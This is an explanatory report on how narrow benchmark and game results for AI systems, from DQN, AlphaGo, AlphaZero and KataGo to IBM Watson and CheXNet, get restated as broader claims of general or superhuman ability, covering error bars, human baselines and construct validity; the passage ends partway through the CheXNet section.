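# How narrow superhuman benchmark results get inflated into general capability claims

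## What does a benchmark score show, and what does a claim of general ability add?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and, often, with people. For example, a program and a group of doctors might read the same scans, or a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) might take a bar exam. When the system scores higher, people often restate the result as a claim about radiology, law or intelligence in general. Inflation is restating a result more broadly than its evidence supports. The opposite error, underclaiming, is stating less than the evidence supports or citing an old failure as if it still held. Recognizing either error requires some knowledge of how a score is produced and what conclusions it can support.

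### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same program on several machines to see which suited them. In the 1980s, speech recognition and machine translation researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up a related practice called the Common Task Framework. Competitors each build a system using the same public training data, and a referee scores the entries.

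A benchmark's test set is the collection of questions, images or programming problems that the system must answer. Developers should keep it apart from the training data, which the system learns from. If test questions or answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may partly reflect recall. Ground truth means the answers that the scorers treat as correct. A proof can settle the answer in a mathematics contest, but the answer for a medical scan may be the majority opinion of a few doctors, who can all be wrong. A metric combines the marks on single questions into one number, such as the percentage correct. The human baseline is the score that a particular group of people achieved under stated conditions, which researchers compare with the system's score.

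*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, into its aim, task and metric. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short arithmetic word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. Because the metric ignores the working, good reasoning with a slip in the last line earns nothing and a lucky guess earns full marks.

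### How precise is a score?

Suppose a system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates two things that the 85% could describe: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these 100 questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger set of questions like them. Readers usually care about generalized accuracy, but the 100 questions are only a sample from that larger set.

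The standard error measures how much a score would vary from one such sample to another. For questions with only right or wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the share correct and n the number of questions:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 85% on a 100-question test has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 7 points, so it runs from roughly 78% to 92%. If people scored 80% on the same test, their score falls inside that interval, and the system has not clearly beaten them.

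The human score of 80 is also an estimate. If it also comes from 100 questions, its standard error is 4 points. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference between two scores takes the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which gives 5.4 points. The interval around the system's 5-point lead then runs from about −5 to +15. With 1,000 questions on each side, it would run from about 2 to 8, which would support the claim that the system beat these people.

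If the system and the people answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually narrows the interval. Questions that come in related groups widen it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the correct standard error to be three times the naive one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the simple formula is also unreliable on small tests and near the ends of the scale. It would give a system with 100 out of 100 an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that the score has no uncertainty. An older alternative, the Wilson interval, gives about 96 to 100. For 85 out of 100 it gives 77 to 91, which includes the human score of 80, so the earlier conclusion still holds.

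### Better than which people?

"Superhuman" means scoring above a human baseline, which may be the score of average people, typical experts, or the best expert. These baselines differ widely on a specialist test. On a four-option organic chemistry exam, most adults would score little better than the 25% expected from guessing, so a system that got 40% correct could beat average people and still fail the exam.

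*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses "superhuman" in its strictest sense, for systems that outperform all humans. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) The paper's scale starts at the level of an unskilled human and moves through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults before reaching superhuman. The paper puts the chess computer Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level, one below superhuman.

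A percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues include only people who have the relevant skill, so they would rank a system's English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could reach the 99th percentile in physics within that sample and still score below the median physicist.

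Published comparisons often use the middle sense. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, while Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite scores of 85 to 88% for leading models. That puts the models above typical experts, but the 70% average doesn't show how well the best chemist in the group did. Romero and colleagues propose replacing such averages with a scale for the whole world population. On a base-10 version, a tenth as many people succeed at each higher level of difficulty. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from samples such as the PISA school tests, which makes the scale an estimate. Separately, baselines can also go wrong because of how researchers recruit and test people.

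### Five levels of claim

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, makes a convenient running example. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that answers 15 of 20 Olympiad problems correctly. Five statements about that system, each reaching further than the one above it, might go like this:

| Level of claim | Statement | Further evidence it needs |
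|---|---|---|
| Score | It solved 15 of these 20 problems. | Sound ground truth, a stated set-up, a check for contamination |
| Task | It solves about three-quarters of Olympiad problems. | New problems of the same kind, and enough of them |
| Skill | It is good at mathematical reasoning. | Other kinds of mathematics test that agree, and signs that recall does not explain the result |
| Job | It can do a mathematician's work. | Deployment evidence: measurements from real work, including randomised trials |
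| General ability | It matches a well-educated adult across the board. | Tests of many unrelated abilities, with a broad human baseline |

Inferring ability at a task from a benchmark score is mostly a matter of sampling. With only 20 problems, the estimate is imprecise, and the Wilson interval for a score of 15 runs from about 53% to 89%. The inference also depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, data and working conditions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, another mathematics contest, which forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME problems would therefore not predict success on the same problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also note that models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same type as those in GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

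The kind of evidence changes when a claim moves from a task to a skill. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. For example, accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts reasoning with a person's height, which researchers can measure with a tape measure, whereas they have to infer reasoning from indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

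Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims that one might draw from a system's accuracy on Olympiad problems. The first, that the system can also answer a textbook's linear algebra questions, is a modest inference from one criterion to another. Researchers can easily check it by giving the system the textbook questions and seeing whether Olympiad scores predict the results. This check can succeed even if psychologists never agree on what mathematical reasoning is. The second claim is that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. To support it, researchers must show that the test correlates with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and does not merely track something else, such as memory (discriminant validity). They must also show that it covers the parts of reasoning that contests leave out, including common sense and adaptability.

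When Salaudeen and colleagues apply the scheme to GPQA, they find that much of that evidence is missing from the original GPQA paper. Experts wrote the questions and outscore non-experts on them, which supports a claim about answering multiple-choice science questions. A claim about general reasoning needs more evidence. They note that GPQA's makers had not checked whether its scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and that it remains unclear whether the questions measure reasoning or specialist knowledge and memory. They do not conclude that GPQA is a bad test. Their point is that the same score can support one inference but not another, which they take from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

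A job includes many tasks that no contest tests. A mathematician chooses which problems deserve attention, reads other people's proofs for errors, and supervises students. Whether a system can do these things is an empirical question, and skill at one task only weakly predicts skill at another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions while still struggling to count the objects in an image. Examples of particular failures go out of date quickly, and a gap in the evidence does not make a claim of general ability false. A system with a high Olympiad score may well do excellent research, but the evidence for that would be the research itself.

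General ability requires breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues describe how to test for something like this across ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. A system would face several private tasks for each faculty. Outside auditors would check the tasks and results, and a large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. A score below the human median on even one faculty would count as a significant weakness. An Olympiad result is evidence about two or three of the ten. Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the available benchmarks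 for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so in early 2026 nobody could have run the full test with existing benchmarks.

Although general ability comes after job in the table's bottom two rows, evidence of general ability does not by itself show that a system can do a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests do not replace evaluation in the setting where people will use the system. Even if a system did well across all ten faculties, the claim about the mathematician's job would need separate evidence.

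Company announcements often go from the first row to the third or beyond in one sentence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for Claude. It recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

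### When a few benchmarks stand in for general progress

Raji and colleagues argue that individual announcements are only part of the problem, because whole research fields adopt a handful of benchmarks as proxies for general progress. In their view, claims can then become inflated without anyone exaggerating. The title of their paper, "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

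Their two cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks with a harder successor, SuperGLUE. One of ImageNet's creators said it was an attempt to map the entire world of objects, yet 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's makers wanted to test general language understanding. They gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and file formats, without a theory of what understanding consists of. SuperGLUE ended up with eight tasks: four on question answering, two on inference, one on word senses and one on working out which words refer to the same thing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this result on eight English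 tasks "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues go beyond criticising these two and argue that no dataset could measure general capability, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. Adding more tasks does not solve this. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. Burnell and colleagues in effect disagree with the strong version of this argument, since they think test-makers can use a theory of cognition to decide what to test. The milder version is hard to dispute, but Salaudeen and colleagues add a qualification: training methods that do better across several benchmarks also tend to do better on new tasks. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which of two methods is better, even if it is a poor guide to how much either one can do.

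A review by Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, gives better evidence of how common weak foundations are than two case studies can. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded these papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of these benchmarks a reader could not tell a real lead from the 85-against-80 kind. While 78.2% defined what they measured, the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

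These figures are somewhat uncertain because one expert did the primary coding of most papers, and where two coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, some of which feature heavily in product announcements. A score can also be correct without a statistical test. Bean and colleagues, who provide a checklist for benchmark makers, judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They ask for more clarity where readers overextend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

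## What did victories in games show, and what was read into them?

Games avoid some of the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found in other benchmarks. The rules decide who won, so nobody disputes the ground truth. A program can play thousands of games, which narrows the error bars, and a developer can invite the best player in the world to compete against it. Perhaps for these reasons, people have drawn very broad conclusions from victories in games. Scientific American wrote that Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 had signalled an era "of machines overtaking humanity".

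How widely a game result applies depends a good deal on what the developer built. A learning method consists of a type of neural network, a rule for adjusting it and a set of training settings. Applying the method to a particular game produces a trained system. A method can work on fifty games even though each system it produces plays only one of them. Developers have called both methods and systems "general", sometimes in the same announcement, and readers tend to picture one machine that can do many things.

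### Atari: one method and 49 networks

In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, describes the program, a deep Q-network (DQN). It used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, in this case the game score. DQN received the pixels on the screen and learned to estimate how many points each joystick action would eventually bring. The researchers chose the settings by experimenting on five games and kept them fixed for the other 44. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games.

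The human comparison was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days. The paper puts DQN on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (tester − random)

If random play earned 100 points, the tester 1,100 and DQN 850, DQN's normalised score would be 75. Mnih and colleagues counted a score of 75 or more as "human-level", and DQN reached it on 29 games. The title therefore rests on a program that beat one tester, or came within a quarter of that tester's score, on slightly more than half of the games. DQN made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning.

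The DQN paper states in its methods section that DeepMind trained a different network on each game, but its abstract describes "the first artificial agent" able to learn to excel at a diverse array of tasks. The public announcement, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), went further. It called DQN a "general purpose learning agent", relabelled the tester a "professional human player" and invited readers to imagine asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The study site Brain Drip now says that DQN achieved "superhuman performance" on 29 games when measured against several testers.

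The claim about the method was sound, since the same settings worked on 44 games that had not been used to choose them. The Atari scores were not evidence for the claim about the trip, which was a guess. Software that plans trips now exists, but it grew out of language models trained on text.

### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. At the start of 2016, most people in the field thought computers were still at amateur level. *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016) described how DeepMind's program combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one proposing moves and the other predicting the winner. DeepMind first trained the networks on 30 million moves from expert games, until they predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved them by having them play against each other. AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against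 other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, 4–1.

The Seoul match compared AlphaGo with the best experts, on a full-sized board and without a handicap, but it lasted only five games. AlphaGo won four, which gives a Wilson interval of about 38% to 96% for its win rate, so the match alone could not show that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Later games did show this. Across 74 official games, Lee's win was the only one that any version of AlphaGo lost to a person.

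DeepMind gave its scientific paper a title limited to the task, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Its public statements were broader but hedged. Hassabis wrote that the methods were "general-purpose" and might one day help with climate modelling and disease analysis. In *Go figure! Game victory seen as artificial intelligence milestone*, Dunham (2016) of Reuters reported hopes for uses in phone assistants and medical diagnosis, along with Hassabis's remark that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games where a human expert needs thousands. After the Seoul match, Google said that its methods could make strong Go and Atari players, but that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was "still a long way" off.

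Those forecasts have held up fairly well. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Like AlphaGo, it relies on deep neural networks, but it learned from known protein structures and does not use tree search or practice games. Its success supports the hope that deep learning would help science more than it supports the idea that a Go program's skill would carry over.

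### AlphaZero and the four hours

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, this time without any human games to learn from. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, began with a randomly initialised network and the rules of the game. The program, AlphaZero, played against itself, using the network to guide a search at every move. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

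loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the probability assigned by the search, and p is the probability the network assigned before the search. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The network gradually learns to predict the search's conclusions without searching, and a better network makes the next search better. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, which is a good indication of how general the method is, but the method does need a perfect simulator of the rules and a clear result at the end of every game.

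DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of the three games, but in the preprint's abstract it claimed "superhuman performance in many challenging domains". Those domains were three board games. No person played against AlphaZero. The claim that it was superhuman was an inference from its wins over programs that already beat the best people. In chess, it beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. VentureBeat later shortened the preprint's "world-champion program" to "a world champion".

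The most repeated detail was that AlphaZero had mastered chess in four hours. After four hours of training, AlphaZero's estimated rating, based on games at one second per move, passed Stockfish's. The version that played the match trained for about nine hours. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated practice games in parallel, so four hours of practice games took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

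Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, argued that AlphaZero had far more computing power and that the Stockfish version was out of date. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Chess.com, which Pineta copied to a chess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so all his team's work on deciding when Stockfish should take longer over a move was useless. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. DeepMind declined to comment while the paper was under review.

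The full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, addressed most of these criticisms. ChessBase reported that Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory, tables of solved endgames, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move in the new match. DeepMind also played matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a library of prepared openings. In the main match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Counting a draw as half a point, it took 64% of the points in 2017 and 57% in 2018. The critics were right that the first match was inconclusive, and AlphaZero's margin shrank under better conditions, but it was still the stronger player.

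DeepMind's announcement and the journal's summary of the 2018 paper did not clearly distinguish the method from the systems it produced. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the announcement, introduced "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master three games, although the network that plays Go cannot play chess. The journal headed its summary of *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Sifre and colleagues, 2018) "One program to rule them all". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) more exactly credits AlphaZero with playing three games "with one architecture". Several paragraphs in, DeepMind's announcement also includes the caveat that AI systems can master specific skills but often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

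### AlphaStar and the terms of the contest

Players take turns in board games, so physical speed doesn't matter. In the video game StarCraft II, two players build and command armies at the same time, and a program can click faster than any person. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Game Arena* that DeepMind's AlphaStar "rivaled top professional players". Whether it did depends on which matches are counted and the conditions under which they were played.

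In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The game's three factions have different units, but these matches used only one map and one faction, Protoss, which TLO doesn't normally play. AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, but players pointed out that in battle it had bursts of speed and precision that no person could match. MaNa won the one live game, against a newer version that had to use the camera.

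DeepMind tested AlphaStar under stricter conditions for the scientific paper that autumn. AlphaStar now used a camera view, had a limit on its actions in any five seconds, and played all three factions anonymously against ordinary opponents on the game's public ladder. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. The paper's title uses the term "Grandmaster level", the name of the ladder's top league, which matches the evidence. By this report's definitions, AlphaStar was superhuman relative to typical skilled players, but the best players could still beat it. It also used a separate network for each faction.

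### KataGo and the program that beat it

AlphaZero's method soon spread beyond DeepMind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and was then the strongest one publicly available. They wanted to know whether a program that plays extremely well on average also plays well in the worst case.

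Their attacking program, the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its only advantage was that it could submit any position to a frozen copy of KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. It began with random weights and trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved it to later versions each time its win rate passed a threshold, and then gradually allowed KataGo more search.

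The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained on, a few stones left inside the opponent's territory can stop it from counting, even if those stones could not have survived further play. The adversary left such stones, KataGo passed as though the area were safe, and the adversary then passed too and won on the count. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

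Someone could reasonably dismiss that as a technicality. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, which left its strength about the same. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and this one exploits a weakness in how KataGo plays. It gets KataGo to form a large group of stones connected in a loop, surrounds the group while KataGo fails to respond to the danger, and captures all of it.

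KataGo's strength depends on its number of "visits", roughly the search steps it runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the patched version at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the unpatched version at ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

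The adversary was a poor Go player. According to the researchers' archive of *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the study's authors and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

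People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits and also Leela Zero, a different Go program. He won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against the strongest bot then available there. He even beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a top human player virtually certain to beat anyone.

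Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added games with the looping attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted. In 2024 members of the group tested three remedies: training on hand-built positions featuring the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new variations on the looping attack.

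KataGo still beats every opponent who plays normal Go, including professionals, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise. The benchmark result therefore supports a claim about task performance, provided the claim specifies the kind of opponent. "No human can beat it" stopped being true when Pelrine beat it. A claim about skill, that KataGo understands Go better than any person, is harder to defend when it loses a whole group in a way that even amateurs would avoid. The distinction between performance and skill matters more outside Go, where people may have a strong motive to look for such weaknesses.

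### IBM Watson, from quiz show to cancer clinic

IBM came close to marketing Watson, its question-answering computer, as a doctor, which DeepMind never did with AlphaGo. In 2011, Watson won a match on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the most successful players in the show's history. Contestants read and hear a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. Watson received each clue as text and worked the buzzer electronically, with more consistent timing than people could manage. It finished the two-game match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

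The day after the last episode, IBM announced a project to bring Watson's technology into medicine. It then developed a cancer adviser with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, and sold it to hospitals in several countries as Watson for Oncology. But the quiz had tested whether Watson could find the one agreed answer to a clue, which somebody had usually written down already. A cancer patient may have several defensible treatments, the records are full of gaps and abbreviations, and the real test of the advice is how the patient fares months or years later.

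Hospital evaluations mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. At Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, its advice matched that of a panel of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. For colon cancer at a South Korean hospital, it matched the doctors' choice of treatment only about half the time. Some of the disagreements were not mistakes, because local guidelines, drug prices and insurance rules differ from those in New York. Agreement with doctors also cannot show that patients did better, and no randomised trial showed that patients lived longer because their doctors had used Watson.

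Other evidence was less favourable to Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without putting it into regular use. The university's auditors criticised the contracts and payments but said they were not judging the technology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents, which said doctors had found that Watson made unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. The documents also showed that Watson's training had relied on small numbers of invented patients. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm in 2022.

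On this record, the claim about cancer care failed. The *Jeopardy!* win was real, but it was never evidence for that claim. The trouble began when the product reached hospitals before anyone had gathered the evidence needed to support the claim. Watson's failure is equally poor evidence of what later, very different systems can do for oncologists.

### How general language models play in 2026

A single trained language model can draft a letter and play chess, poker or a party game without separate training for each. It is general in a way that AlphaZero was not, but it is much weaker at chess.

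Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had leading models from early 2026 play one another, without outside tools, at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk, lie and vote to find the secret killers among them. In chess, a model received the position as text and had to reply with a legal move, and it lost the game after four failed attempts. Each pair played 40 games of chess, and each pair in the poker tournament played 20,000 hands.

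| Model | Chess rating (weakest model = 0) | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, folding far too often, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most at poker. The samples are large enough that luck does not explain the reversal. A model's high score in one game was therefore a poor guide to its performance in another, and calling the winner of any of these contests the best "strategic reasoner" would inflate the result. The models also differed in reliability at chess, where Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game and the weakest models often needed more than ten, mostly late in the game when they could no longer rely on memorised openings.

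Later models play better chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen, Princeton University, October 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. Both ratings are well above the average player's, which is about 1,500, but below grandmaster level. Each is based on only 32 games against chess engines and has no error bars, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

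The Princeton researchers' model, Queen, reached a rating of 2,697, which they describe as typical of a grandmaster and well above every leading general model. Queen contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela, and its language part puts that network's assessment of the position into words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the engine network alone rates 2,987, while the language part without it lost all 32 games. Its 514 rating mostly means "very weak", because a player who never wins or draws hardly has a measurable rating. The researchers' comparison is thus between a program that contains a chess engine's network and general models that had no engine.

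General models can also help to write game-playing programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the better of two such designs scored about 5 to 7% against Stockfish at chess, and at most about 1% against Kingsrow, a specialist checkers engine. An easier way to get strong chess is to let the model run an existing engine. Game Arena reasonably forbids this because it measures what models can do unaided. A working assistant that can run software has no such restriction, so citing Game Arena's ratings as the limit of how well it could play chess would understate its ability.

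## On what evidence was software said to read scans better than doctors?

A chest X-ray has no rules that determine the right answer, as a game of Go does, so researchers comparing software with doctors must first decide whose reading counts as correct. That decision shaped one of the best-known claims in medical AI. In November 2017, a Stanford University machine learning group led by Andrew Ng released a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) about CheXNet, a program that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Within days, the university, Ng and the press were saying that software could diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting scans.

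### The CheXNet test

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used ChestX-ray14, a dataset the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released that September. It held 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, and software had labelled each image for up to 14 findings by searching the text of the original radiology reports. The Stanford group took a neural network already trained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained the network to separate images labelled "pneumonia" from the rest.

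For the comparison with CheXNet, four Stanford radiologists independently labelled 420 of the X-rays. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one was a chest specialist. For each case they saw a single frontal image, without a side view, earlier scans or the patient's history. Rajpurkar and colleagues list these restrictions as limitations and note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. CheXNet also worked from the single image, but only the radiologists lost information they would normally use.

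Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms such as fever and cough, and often from blood tests, as well as from images. On an X-ray, it can look much like fluid, blood or a collapsed part of the lung. Nobody checked the 420 images against laboratory results or what later happened to the patients. The same four radiologists provided both the human baseline and the answer key. The researchers scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of each possible set of three.

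### Sensitivity, specificity and F1

Suppose 20 of 100 X-rays show pneumonia according to the ground truth. Reader A flags 23 images, 15 real cases and 8 false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of the other images that the reader does not flag, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Reader B flags only 12 images, 10 of them correctly. B has lower sensitivity and higher specificity, so neither reader is better on both measures.

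The F1 score combines the two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × cases found / (2 × cases found + false alarms + cases missed)

| Reader | Cases found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 cases in 100 X-rays | 15 | 5 | 8 | 75% | 90% | 0.70 |
| B, 20 cases in 100 X-rays | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 97.5% | 0.63 |
| A, 20 cases in 1,000 X-rays | 15 | 5 | 98 | 75% | 90% | 0.23 |

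F1 weights missed cases and false alarms equally, though a doctor may consider one worse than the other. It also depends on how common the disease is. In the last row, reader A is as good as before, but the disease is rarer, so false alarms outnumber the real cases. Gichoya and Borstelmann explain in *Will the computer see you now?*, their account of a January 2018 discussion with the CheXNet team, that the team picked the 420 images to include at least 50 with each label. An F1 score from such a set doesn't apply to a clinic where pneumonia is less common.

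A program that outputs probabilities can behave like reader A or reader B, depending on the threshold probability at which it flags an image. Plotting its sensitivity and specificity at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a random pneumonia image than to a random image without pneumonia. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. A radiologist who answers only yes or no is a single point on the same plot.

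### The first version and its retellings

In the first version of the preprint, dated 14 November, the area under CheXNet's curve was 0.788, and all four radiologists' points lay below the curve. For each radiologist, there was therefore some threshold at which CheXNet did better. That threshold may have differed between radiologists, whereas a hospital would have to choose one in advance. The radiologists' average also lay below the curve, but this adds little because the curve bulges upwards, so the average of several points exactly on it would also fall below it.

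The strength of the claim varied within the preprint itself. The title referred to "radiologist-level" detection, the abstract to a level "exceeding practicing radiologists", and the results section to a level "matching or exceeding radiologists".

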